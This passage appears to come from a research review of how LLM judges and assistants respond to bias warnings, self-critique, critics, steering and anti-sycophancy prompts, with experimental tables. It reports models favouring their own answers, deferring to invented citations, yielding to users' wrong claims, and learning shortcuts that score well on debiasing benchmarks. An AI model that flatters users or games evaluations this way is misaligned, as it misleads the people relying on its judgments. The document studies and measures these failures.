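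| Claude: external critic | 97.8 | 96.4 | 87.6 | 81.2 | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| gpt-oss: standard | 95.0 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 92.4 | 95.2 |
| gpt-oss: warning | 94.4 | 89.0 | 86.0 | 82.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| gpt-oss: self-critique | 95.8 | 92.8 | 89.4 | 82.4 | 96.2 | 97.2 |
| gpt-oss: external critic | 97.2 | 91.4 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 91.4 | 94.0 |
| Gemma: standard | 76.4 | 90.2 | 78.9 | 51.0 | 92.8 | 91.2 |
| Gemma: warning | 75.4 | 95.8 | 81.2 | 74.8 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
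| Gemma: self-critique | 91.6 | 96.2 | 82.5 | 65.6 | 96.2 | 95.6 |
| Gemma: external critic | 89.4 | 92.6 | 82.3 | 61.8 | 91.6 | 88.6 |

Warnings helped most against invented authority, raising accuracy by about 12 points for Claude and gpt-oss and by 24 points for Gemma, which had started near chance. They barely helped against verbosity, where Gemma's accuracy fell by a point. Self-critique raised Gemma's accuracy on verbosity by 15 points, but it helped Claude and Gemma less than the warning did on authority.

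Self-critique was more dependable than warnings, improving accuracy in all 18 combinations of judge and bias shown here. Warnings raised accuracy in 11, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in six, including formatting bias for all three judges. No loss exceeded one percentage point (five cases in 500), so these losses may well be noise. The external critic helped on the three biases in the table that it had been trained to detect. On the three new biases, it lowered accuracy in five of nine combinations, and its three gains were all on authority bias.

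The results for authority and verbosity may differ because the judge can already answer more of the authority questions correctly. Those questions concern popular misconceptions, such as whether hair keeps growing after death, so a judge that stops deferring to the citation can rely on what it learned in training. To choose between a bare "490" and a neatly worked "290", the judge has to do the calculation, and a warning about length doesn't help with that. The judge also had to reply with only its choice, whereas the critic reasoned step by step. In Wilson and Brekke's terms, the verbosity warning may have supplied awareness of the bias when the judge lacked the ability to correct it.

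An earlier experiment by Yang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they told GPT-4o only that their critic had flagged its verdict as biased, its accuracy on the verbosity cases rose from 71.6% to 76.4%. When they gave it the critic's full analysis, its accuracy reached 91.2%. The analysis compared the two answers, so it probably gave GPT-4o some of the information it needed to choose between them. A prompt naming the biases raised the accuracy of another judge, Llama-3.1-70B, from 56.2% to only 57.6%, compared with 94.0% when it had the critic.

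Warnings have also been only partly effective against appeals to authority in math grading. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added persuasive lines to wrong solutions, such as a claim that a mathematics expert had validated the work. All 14 judges tested were susceptible, and prompts designed to counter the persuasion removed only part of the effect.

### The critic that noticed the false claim

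Claude got 106 of the 500 authority cases wrong under the standard prompt. Self-critique corrected 28 of them and the warning 62. Self-critique turned no correct verdict into a wrong one, while the accuracy figures imply that the warning did so in about three cases. Self-critique did worse because it changed too few verdicts.

Yin and colleagues found that the critic typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still labelled the verdict unbiased because the wrong answer was relevant to the question. In their example, Claude chose between two answers to a question about what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. The right answer was a casual, somewhat hesitant statement that there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The wrong one was a claim that Wakefield documented a link in 1998. Claude chose the wrong answer. As critic,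 it noted that the paper was fraudulent, but attributed the choice to relevance and labelled the verdict free of authority bias.

The example is not ideal, because Wakefield's paper existed and the wrong answer arguably describes what it claimed, but it does show the problem. The critic had to say whether authority had *caused* the verdict, which is much harder than saying whether the chosen answer was true. Ms. Green faced the same difficulty with her impression of the job candidate. Almost any verdict has a possible explanation other than bias, and a single verdict gives the critic little basis for ruling it out.

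The prompt made this worse by telling the critic to find bias only on clear, specific evidence and to answer "No" in ambiguous cases. That protects correct verdicts, which may be why self-critique overturned none of them, but it also lets a verdict stand when its cause is unclear. A critic asked only to check the chosen answer's claims might have corrected more. Yin and colleagues didn't test that version, so the result applies only to this form of self-critique, not to rechecking in general.

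### Naming the exact bias or asking about any bias

A user often won't know which bias to name. Yin and colleagues therefore gave Claude two less specific critiques. In one, they asked whether "any systematic bias" had influenced the verdict. In the other, they defined all seven biases without saying which applied. The table shows the change in accuracy from the standard prompt, in percentage points.

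| Bias | Exact bias named | Any bias | All seven defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | +4.6 | +0.8 | +3.8 |
| Bandwagon | +2.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Sentiment | +3.4 | +3.8 | +3.4 |
| Authority | +5.6 | +2.0 | +5.6 |
| Confidence | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Formatting | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

They conclude that a general critique is nearly as effective as one that names the bias, which seems too generous. Across these six biases, the average gain was 2.8 points when the critique named the exact bias, 2.0 when it gave the full list and 1.1 when it asked the open question. The open question did as well as the others on sentiment but helped little on verbosity, where a second look alone isn't enough. Perhaps the critic checks the numbers only when the prompt marks length as suspect. Someone who can't predict the bias would do better to list the likely ones than to ask about bias in general.

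The evidence is less consistent for instructions given *before* the judgment. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested five older models with two prompts, one that described four biases and a general one that only told the model to check itself for bias. When a false majority claim supported the worse of two answers, average accuracy was 47% with neither prompt, 66% with the biases described and 57% with the general prompt. On chemistry questions with ten options, the general prompt did better than the descriptions, with accuracy of 50% with neither prompt, 48% with the biases described and 58% with the general prompt. The two prompts worked about equally well against false authority on both kinds of question.

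### When the cue always marks the wrong answer

In all six tables of cases that Yin and colleagues used here, the cue favours the worse answer. A judge could therefore earn a good debiasing score on the benchmark by distrusting every citation.

Suppose a judge knows the answer to 400 of 500 questions and can't tell the two answers apart on the other 100. Its accuracy then depends on how it treats a citation when it is unsure:

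| When unsure, the judge | Citation on the wrong answer | Citation on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the cited answer | 80% | 100% |
| Ignores the citation and guesses | 90% | 90% |
| Prefers the uncited answer | 100% | 80% |

A benchmark with only the first kind of case would rank the judge that distrusts citations above the one that ignores them. The warnings may encourage this distrust, because they describe the cue much as the benchmark applies it, including the right answer's unsure tone.

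Wang and colleagues' results give some reason to suspect that judges do learn the shortcut. They also showed the judges five worked examples per bias. In the representative examples they print for authority and majority claims, the expert or the crowd was wrong. On the paired answers, judges averaged 64% accuracy with no majority claim in the prompt, and 74% with a false claim and the worked examples. If the examples had taught them only to ignore the crowd, accuracy should have returned to about 64%. The judges may have scored higher because they chose whichever answer the crowd rejected, or because the examples made them better in general. We can't tell which happened without a run that includes the examples but no majority claim.

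However, any discounting of citations or length was only partial. A judge that always chose the uncited answer would have scored 100% on the authority cases, but Gemma scored only 74.8% with the warning. The verbosity warning also did not make judges choose the shorter answer every time.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tested increasingly strict instructions against rewarding citations. On pairs with equivalent content, the commercial judges stopped preferring the answer that merely looked well cited. They still chose correctly in at least 93% of cases where one answer was clearly wrong. According to the study, the risk is in pairs where both answers are correct but one has more complete support or more specific reasoning. A judge that has learned to treat citations as superficial could overlook that difference.

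A researcher could test whether a warning overcorrects by preparing four versions of each pair of answers, with an invented citation on neither answer, the wrong one, the right one, or both. She would run each version with and without the warning and keep the wording otherwise identical, whereas Yin and colleagues also made some right answers more casual. An invented citation has no bearing on which answer is correct, so a well-corrected judge should be equally accurate on all four versions. If the warned judge does worse when the citation is on the right answer than when there is none, it has overcorrected. Adding a set with genuine, relevant citations would show whether the warning also makes the judge discount evidence it should use.

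### Expert notes that can mislead or help

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with judges that could investigate by running code, querying databases and inspecting files. Each judge was given the record of an AI agent's work and decided whether the agent had completed its task. It then judged the same work again with a note claiming that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. The note was therefore correct only when the judge's first verdict had been wrong, and misleading otherwise.

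With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, adding the note reversed 18% of the correct verdicts and fixed 30% of the wrong ones. Brown and colleagues then added one line warning that any earlier review might be unreliable or adversarial and telling the judge to reach its own conclusion. This reduced the harmful changes to 5% and the helpful ones to 12%. The line made the judge less responsive to the note whether or not the note was right.

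Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the judge is right when it and the reviewer disagree. If that proportion is p, the warning preserves 13 points of accuracy on the judge's correct verdicts and gives up 18 on its wrong ones. It therefore pays only when

0.13p > 0.18(1 − p), or p > 0.58.

With a careful reviewer and a weak judge, the warning would make the results worse. This assumes the same rates apply outside the experiment. They may not, because Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of cue the judge would face.

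The lost benefit was also mixed, since only about a third of the helpful changes came from better investigation. In many of the others, the judge went along with a note that happened to be right. An ideal instruction would prevent that deference but preserve the changes that came from investigation. Neither of two other methods achieved this. A checklist that made the judge cite evidence for each requirement cut harmful changes only to 16% and helpful ones to 19%, and a second pass to look for unsupported failure verdicts left the rates at 16% and 29%.

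In two-thirds of Sonnet's harmful changes, the judge had investigated and stated the right conclusion but then sided with the note, so more information about the work would not have helped.

### Training a judge to resist the cues

Training offers a useful comparison with instruction, though it changes the judge's weights. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a benchmark of 12 biases and measured what share of a judge's correct verdicts each bias overturned. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the overall share was 26.9%. Ordinary training as a judge reduced it to 20.7%, and training that included examples of the biases reduced it to 10.8%.

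That measure counts only correct verdicts that become wrong, so it can't reveal overcorrection. The accuracy figures can:

| Judge | Without the cues | With the cues | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.8% | 61.4% | −10.4 |
| Ordinary training | 73.1% | 64.9% | −8.2 |
| Training with biased examples | 72.1% | 77.4% | +5.3 |

After training on biased examples, the judge did better when the cues were present. Most of the cues in the benchmark favour the worse answer, so the most likely explanation is that the judge had learned to treat them as signs of a bad answer. The training data would teach this, because it included extra wrong answers written to have features such as citations and confident wording. Rewriting the test answers may instead have made the worse ones easier to spot, although two people who checked 100 rewritten cases found that 97 kept the original quality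 order.

Yang and colleagues saw the shortcut more directly when they trained a version of their critic on bias labels alone, without written reasoning. The critic tended to treat the shorter answer as correct. This rule works perfectly on their verbosity cases but would fail on almost any real set of answers.

Zhou and colleagues found that adding biased examples to the training data helped only up to a point. With none, the judge agreed with the correct preferences on a general benchmark 61.6% of the time. With one biased example for every four ordinary ones, agreement was 60.7%, and raising the ratio further didn't reduce the number of verdicts the cues overturned. With equal numbers of each, agreement fell to 53.2%. Training therefore carries the same risk as a warning, but its effects persist in every later task.

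### Naming a famous experiment

A warning might also work by telling the model what result the experimenter expects. Models are trained on many descriptions of famous psychology experiments, including how participants behaved. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* tested whether naming the experiment changes a model's behaviour.

One test adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of a line after several others have all given the same wrong answer. In such studies, about a third of people's answers follow the group. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, gpt-oss-120b never followed the group in 120 trials. When the prompt said that the model was taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, it followed the group 83.3% of the time. In some responses it stated the correct length and then deferred to the group. When strings of invented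 symbols replaced the lines, naming the experiment raised the rate from zero to 39.2%. Two Llama models almost never conformed, with or without the name.

Naming the bias also produced the framing effect in gpt-oss-120b. People tend to prefer a sure outcome when a choice is described in terms of gains, and a gamble when the same choice is described in terms of losses. Without the name, how often the model took the sure option differed by 2 percentage points between the two descriptions. With the name, the difference was 62 points, and 79 on an unfamiliar scenario. Naming did not produce the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a failing project because of what they have already spent.

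Mentioning a bias to gpt-oss-120b can thus produce one that was otherwise absent, the opposite of the intended effect. The model may have recognised the experiment and played the role of a participant. More simply, it may have taken the word "conformity" as a hint about what to do. Giving the model the wrong name for an experiment would help to separate these explanations, but the study did not try this.

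These prompts named an effect but included no instruction to resist it, so they aren't bias warnings. Yin and colleagues used the same model as a judge and gave it a bandwagon warning, in which they named the tendency to follow the majority and told the judge to ignore what others believed. Its accuracy went from 88.4% to 89.0%, with no sign of a surge in conformity. The safest reading is that prompt writers should tell the judge what to do about a bias as well as name it.

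A model that acts out conformity because the prompt suggests it might also act out impartiality when warned about a bias, for example by choosing the answer that looks less impressive. Researchers could test this by warning a judge about citations when the prompt instead contains a claim that most people prefer one answer. If that warning worked as well as one about bandwagon bias, the improvement would not have come from knowing which bias was present.

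## Awareness: self-preference when the judge cannot see the influence

A judge warned about invented citations can look for them in the text. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers beyond what their quality warrants, usually has no such marker. Suppose a researcher compares two models as summarisers and uses one of them as the judge. The prompt contains an article and two unsigned summaries. If she adds "Don't favour your own summary", the judge has to identify its own summary before it can follow the instruction.

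A judge may favour its own summary without knowing that it wrote it. One explanation of self-preference is self-recognition, in which the judge detects its own writing and favours it. Another is familiarity. Models may favour text with low perplexity, meaning text whose next word they find easy to predict, and their own writing tends to be like that. If familiarity causes the bias, a warning about authorship would name the wrong influence.

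### Justified and harmful self-preference

A judge that prefers its own answers may also be right. Suppose three judges each compare their own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two answers is correct each time:

| Judge | Own answer correct | Chooses it when correct | Chooses it when wrong | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% |
| B | 60 | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 80% |
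| C | 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 40% |

A and B have the same win rate, but A makes no mistakes and B chooses half of its own wrong answers. C usually votes for its rival, so it doesn't seem to favor itself, but it still chooses a quarter of its own wrong answers.

The same thing happens with real judges. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, and then had each model rank all eight answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing answers, largely because the panel also liked its answers best. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own above only 18.8%. To allow for quality, the researchers subtracted the rank each model gave its own answer from the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. By this measure both models favoured themselves, Claude by 0.97 places and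 Qwen by 0.32.

However, this measure can't show which is right when the author and the other judges disagree, and doctors have not finished checking the answers. Questions with checkable answers avoid that problem. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges against seven rival models on maths, general knowledge and programming questions. It measured how often a judge chose its own answer when only the rival's was correct. This is the harmful rate, which is 50% for judge B above.

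On maths questions where only one of the two answers was correct, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct 97.3% of the time. But when only the rival's answer was correct, it still chose its own 86.2% of the time, which is its harmful rate. Both figures can be high because the model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge always chose its own answer, and that answer was correct in 95 of 100 cases where only one answer was correct. Then 95% of its votes would be justified, but its harmful rate would be 100%. Stronger models tended to have higher harmful rates, most clearly on maths and general knowledge, though they gave fewer wrong answers.

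Chen and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict lowered the harmful rate. The figures for Qwen2.5-32B are typical in direction:

| Questions | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long-reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |
| General knowledge | 76.0% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| Programming | 50.2% | 30.1% | 5.4% |

The rate fell at both steps for all five models tested this way, on all three kinds of question. The first step is the cleaner comparison, because the second switches to a separately trained long-reasoning model that judged its own answers and so was wrong on different questions. None of these prompts mentioned self-preference, so any improvement probably came from the judges working out the answer again.

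### Favouritism or a hard question

The harmful rate also has a weakness, because it covers only questions the judge got wrong. The judge probably can't recognise a correct answer to those questions either. It might choose its own wrong answer because it is guessing or because it still rates that answer as correct.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, checked for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the substitute just as often, authorship made no difference. They reran four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, with this control:

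| Judge and task | Chooses its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The rates are average probabilities of a vote, so they differ from those of Chen and colleagues. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the experiments lost statistical significance.

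The average reduction of 98.8% on maths makes the remaining bias look smaller than it is in some judges. Some judges had reductions above 100% because they preferred the substitute to their own answer, and they offset judges such as Qwen2.5-72B, which kept more than a third of its original figure. The Qwen2.5-72B result rests on only 20 questions, but larger models also kept a clear excess on general knowledge. These results suggest that standard measures greatly overstate self-preference, but that a real bias remains in some of the stronger judges.

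Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong maths answers 54% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 34% of the time. A warning that removed all favouritism would therefore still leave it choosing its own wrong answers about 34% of the time, and a tester who expected the rate to fall to zero would wrongly call the warning a failure. To lower the rate further, the model would have to judge the questions better or overcorrect against its own answers.

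Roytburg and colleagues also retested reasoning and call its benefit inconsistent. With reasoning, the excess was lower in 11 of 15 judge-task combinations, but on maths it rose for three of the five judges. The uncorrected harmful rate fell in only seven of the 15, whereas Chen and colleagues had seen it fall in every one. These comparisons are rough because the runs with and without reasoning cover different numbers of cases. Reasoning is still a promising remedy, but the evidence for it is weaker than the first study suggested.

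### Telling the judge not to favour itself

There is little direct evidence on warnings against self-preference. The clearest test is a baseline in *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a small study of a different remedy. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three other models voted on which summary was better, and the study treated the majority vote as the correct verdict. It then sorted the judge's votes into unjustified votes for its own summary, justified votes for its own summary, and correct votes for GPT-3.5's.

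The warning told the judge that evaluators tend to prefer their own outputs, and that models able to recognise their own text favour it because of its low perplexity. It told the judge to be aware of this bias but to "still select your own response if you feel it is objectively better". The warning changed none of the unjustified votes.

The main remedy was steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations as it runs. Barzdukas and colleagues built one type of vector from the average difference in activations between biased and unbiased verdicts, and optimised another directly to change the verdict. They also tried fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. The table shows the share of votes each method changed. An ideal method would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the other two.

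| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Correct votes for rival | Justified votes for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0% | 88% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 8% | 11% |
| Average-difference steering, authors hidden | 97% | 23% | 87% |
| Average-difference steering, authors shown | 97% | 20% | 93% |
| Optimised steering, authors hidden | 97% | 50% | 47% |
| Optimised steering, authors shown | 23% | 83% | 78% |

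The last two figures for the warning are hard to believe. Read literally, they mean that the warned judge kept every wrong vote and reversed nearly every correct one, which it could hardly do without knowing the correct verdicts. More likely, the two figures give the share of votes the warning left unchanged, which would mean it had almost no effect.

The 97% for steering overstates its success, because a judge that always chose its rival's summary would score 100%, 0% and 100% across the three columns, and average-difference steering has similar scores. It seems to have replaced a preference for the judge's own summaries with a preference against them. The optimised vector did less damage to justified votes when authors were hidden, but it still overturned about half of the correct votes of both kinds. Fine-tuning corrected fewer unjustified votes and did much less harm.

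Some of the "unjustified" votes that the warning failed to change may have been reasonable. When people checked the reference verdicts, they agreed with 80.2% of them overall but with only 43.8% in the group that supposedly showed bias. Because the test used one small judge, one wording and uncertain labels, its result is a poor guide to what a warning would do in a current model.

The failure is still unsurprising, because the warning let the judge keep its own summary if it thought that summary was better, and a judge influenced by self-preference presumably does think so. Yin and colleagues' critic had a similar exception for ambiguous cases. A firmer warning without the exception might change more votes, but it could easily penalise good summaries too, as the steering did.

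Ansari and colleagues used much newer judges and a different instruction, which told each judge not to infer or identify which model had produced an answer. All eight judges still favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so by 2.94. The instruction did not remove the bias, and we can't tell whether it reduced it, because every judge received it. If familiarity is the cause, a judge could follow the instruction perfectly and still be just as biased.

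### When the prompt names the author

Ansari and colleagues also repeated 200 of the questions with the author's name on every answer. The judges' preference for their own answers fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, whereas it should have risen if they favour themselves out of something like loyalty. Most of the preference therefore doesn't depend on a visible name, and showing the name doesn't prompt the judges to correct for it.

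Other labels can have a much larger effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the ten judges scored sets of story ingredients instead of prose. Each model had picked 20 one-sentence ingredients from the same list of 200, so the sets didn't reflect anyone's writing style. When the prompt didn't say who had picked each set, some judges scored their own sets higher. This difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the harshness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

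They then labelled each set as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The first label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the second, while the true source of the selection changed them by only 0.02. All ten judges scored sets higher under the "own" label, in most cases because they both raised scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered scores for sets labelled as another model's. The effect was weaker on research proposals, where the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of ten and slightly lowered feasibility scores.

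These results don't necessarily conflict. A model told that an answer came from "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not connect that name with itself, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. The doctors' answers also had a style that the judges could respond to without any label. No experiment has compared the two kinds of label on the same answers, so this explanation is a guess.

An explicit label makes the influence visible to the judge, so a warning could name it, but Chae and colleagues did not test such a warning. A warning is of little use in most cases, because the researcher can leave the label out. This is harder when a model reviews its own work within a single conversation, since the conversation shows who wrote it.

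In self-critique, a model might defend a verdict because it recognises the verdict as its own. Yin and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 an earlier choice between two answers and describing it either as the model's own judgment or as a different model's. After the critique and the second judgment, the results under the two descriptions differed by at most 0.8 percentage points on any of the seven biases.

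This suggests that Claude was not simply defending its earlier verdict when it critiqued itself. But it is only weak evidence about self-preference in the usual sense. The critic saw only which answer the judge had chosen, and the answers came from other sources, so it had none of Claude's own writing to recognise. A judge could be willing to overturn its earlier choices and still favour its own prose.

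### Disguising the author

If the judge responds to its own style, a researcher can try to remove it. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) did this with reading-comprehension answers, each consisting of a choice and a short justification. They had another model replace just two words of the judge's justification with synonyms. The five judges became less likely to identify the answer as their own, and they chose the rival's answer more often when it was the correct one.

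Two checks suggest that the synonyms did not simply make the answers worse. People who compared 500 original and altered answers rated them equal in quality, and the same alterations changed a judge's votes much less when the answers came from two other models. Rewriting code in a different style without changing what it did also reduced self-recognition and made two Llama judges more accurate.

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the remaining clues by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Self-recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. Their explanation is that once the styles match, the judge goes by content and chooses the answer it agrees with.

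That explanation also casts some doubt on what the self-recognition test measures. When the judge's own answer was wrong, judges that claimed an answer as their own also tended to prefer it (correlation 0.63). But a judge asked which of two answers it wrote might reasonably pick the one it agrees with, and it would pick the same one when asked which is better. The correlation would then arise because the same belief produced both replies, not because recognition caused the preference.

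Disguising an answer cannot remove a belief that the judge shares with the answer's author, and it isn't clear that it should. A judge has to rely on what it believes to be correct. The control used by Roytburg and colleagues doesn't count preferences based on shared beliefs as favouritism, since the judge would choose the same mistake from another author. When they applied that control to reading-comprehension questions like these, two small judges showed no self-preference, while Llama-4-Scout still showed an excess of 6.5 points. Changing a few words in an answer can at best remove that kind of excess.

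The researcher comparing two summarisers could avoid the problem by choosing a third model as her judge. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several developers, because a closely related model may not be independent enough. In their data, judges ranked answers from their own family of models 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so it doesn't measure how much a judge favours other models in its family.

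## Motivation: sycophancy and instructions not to agree too readily

A model can hardly miss a user's opinion when the user writes "I believe the answer is B," whereas a model acting as a judge may not recognise its own summary. Telling the model not to agree too readily therefore adds little to its awareness. The instruction has to affect motivation, the second of Wilson and Brekke's conditions, by overriding a tendency to agree, which training may have rewarded.

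Sycophancy means giving a user's view more weight than its support warrants. It is easiest to measure on factual questions, where a researcher can count how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one that the user endorses. A model shows factual sycophancy if, for example, it normally names Canberra as the capital of Australia but says Sydney to a user who thinks it is Sydney.

### Two explanations and what they predict

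The usual explanation is that the model has learned to give answers people approve of. Developers train models partly on ratings of their answers, and answers that affirm the user tend to get higher ratings, so training rewards agreement even when the user is wrong. On this view, the model could give the right answer but instead gives the one the user is likely to prefer.

Alternatively, the model may give too much weight to any claim in its context (the text it is given), whether the claim comes from the user or another source. A useful model has to revise its answers based on what it reads so that it can accept corrections and use search results. It may also treat a user's "I think it's Sydney" as evidence and overestimate how good that evidence is.

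| | If the model seeks approval | If it gives any claim too much weight |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the user makes the claim | Little effect | As much effect, or more if the source seems reliable |
| The user will never see the answer | Less sycophancy | No change |
| An instruction says not to defer to the user | Less agreement with the user only | Less use of other sources too |

If sycophancy comes from approval-seeking, an instruction to stop should work fairly well, because the model can already give the right answer and the user has now asked for it. If it comes from giving too much weight to context, the instruction has to change how the model weighs evidence. The model could overcorrect by discounting everything in the prompt, including an atlas that correctly gives Australia's capital as Canberra.

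### Who makes the claim and who sees the answer

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested these predictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model rated most plausible. The sentence attributed this answer to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a reference work, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

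The models followed false claims from every kind of source, but they followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user. A source had more influence when the prompt described it as right more often (20%, 50% or 90% of the time). For most of the models, a user's report that a tool had returned the answer had nearly as much influence as the tool itself.

In another test, a source such as a professor endorsed one wrong option and the user endorsed a different one. When the models changed their answers, they switched to the source's option more often than the user's. This is hard to explain if the changes come mainly from a tendency to please the user. But the user's identity had some effect, since an unsupported opinion was more influential coming from the user than from an acquaintance.

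The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it and the user would never find out. The user's false belief increased wrong answers by a similar amount in both conditions. The models had not simply ignored the information about the audience, since they could say who would receive the answer and used that information in a side task where one choice earned points only if the user saw the response.

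This is good evidence that the models were not adjusting their answers to whoever was watching, but weaker evidence against a habit of seeking approval. If training rewarded a model for agreeing with users, it may keep agreeing even when nobody is there to reward it. Both versions of the prompt also said that only factual accuracy would affect the score, which could have weakened any tendency to please.

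### Prompts that mention only the user

Shapira and colleagues then tried two instructions against sycophancy. The one they call reflective asks the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether a user's claim is correct before agreeing. The assertive one, which is longer and firmer, tells the model to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not to change its answer "merely because the user pushes back". Neither mentions experts, textbooks or tools. Other researchers have used similar wording, such as the advice in *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) to be sceptical of information "that comes directly from the user".

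To test whether the prompts affected useful updating, the researchers added questions that the models had got wrong, and had the user or a credible source endorse the right answer. The prompts made the frontier models less likely to adopt the user's answer, but also less likely to adopt the credible source's. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87. In two small open models, where the researchers tried steering as well as prompts, the correlation was 0.90.

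A high correlation means that the prompts that reduced sycophancy most also tended to reduce useful updating most. The two reductions need not be equally large. If one prompt cut agreement with users by 40 points and with textbooks by 10, and another cut them by 20 and 5, the correlation would be perfect. The frontier result also covers only eight combinations of model and prompt.

The models differ much more in how readily they change an answer than in how well they distinguish a textbook from a bare opinion. Without any special prompt, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, so Opus looks much less sycophantic. But Opus also adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, on a set of questions where the suggested answer was right half the time. Each model followed the credible source about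 1.3 times as often as the user.

The two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, received the same prompts. The first four rows below show how often each model gave in to different kinds of pressure. The last two rows measure side effects, using each model's accuracy on two knowledge tests with no user claim in the prompt. All figures are percentages.

| | Llama: no prompt | Llama: reflective | Llama: assertive | Qwen: no prompt | Qwen: reflective | Qwen: assertive |
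|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User states a wrong belief or a doubt | 57.4 | 21.8 | 43.2 | 51.3 | 48.3 | 43.6 |
| User wants a particular answer | 57.7 | 4.3 | 19.0 | 73.6 | 41.8 | 35.0 |
| User objects to the model's answer | 84.7 | 25.1 | 46.7 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 35.7 |
| User gives an argument | 89.7 | 79.2 | 89.5 | 72.1 | 70.1 | 75.0 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (academic subjects) | 57.0 | 35.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 57.7 | 52.4 |
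| Accuracy on TriviaQA (trivia) | 62.4 | 37.2 | 53.6 | 39.6 | 22.4 | 20.4 |

On Llama, the reflective prompt reduced yielding to stated beliefs and doubts by more than half, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy by 21 points. The tradeoff was worse on Qwen, where the same prompt reduced yielding by only three points and MMLU accuracy by ten. These accuracy losses would not show up in a test without clean cases.

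The prompt probably didn't reduce Llama's knowledge, since its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of the same kind, rose from 46.4% to 47.5%. Perhaps the request to point out anything doubtful led Llama to comment on some questions when the test required only an answer. That would still be a problem for anyone who needs answers in a fixed format.

The prompts also had uneven effects on other kinds of sycophancy. The reflective prompt cut the share of overly positive feedback that Llama gave on users' work from 49.4% to 25.3%. But Llama's score on a test of whether its personal advice validates users and accepts their framing of a problem went from 92.0% to 95.7%. An instruction that reduces sycophancy about facts or in feedback may not reduce it in personal advice.

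### Wishes and arguments

The kinds of pressure in the table help separate the two explanations, although Shapira and colleagues do not use them for this. A user who writes "I'd be pleased if you said B" offers no evidence for B. Llama gave in to such wishes as often as to stated beliefs and doubts, and Qwen gave in to them much more often. Approval-seeking explains this better than misjudged evidence does.

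Another possible explanation is that the model drifts towards any option the prompt singles out, since the sentence also mentions B. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), every model tested agreed with users more often when a user's challenge named a specific wrong answer than when it didn't.

In both models, both prompts reduced yielding to the user's wishes by a larger proportion than any other kind of yielding. They had little effect when the user gave an argument. With the assertive prompt, Llama gave in to 89.5% of arguments, compared with 89.7% without it, and Qwen gave in slightly more often with the prompt than without it. The arguments were poor; one was that the wording of the question ruled out the other choices, with no explanation of how.

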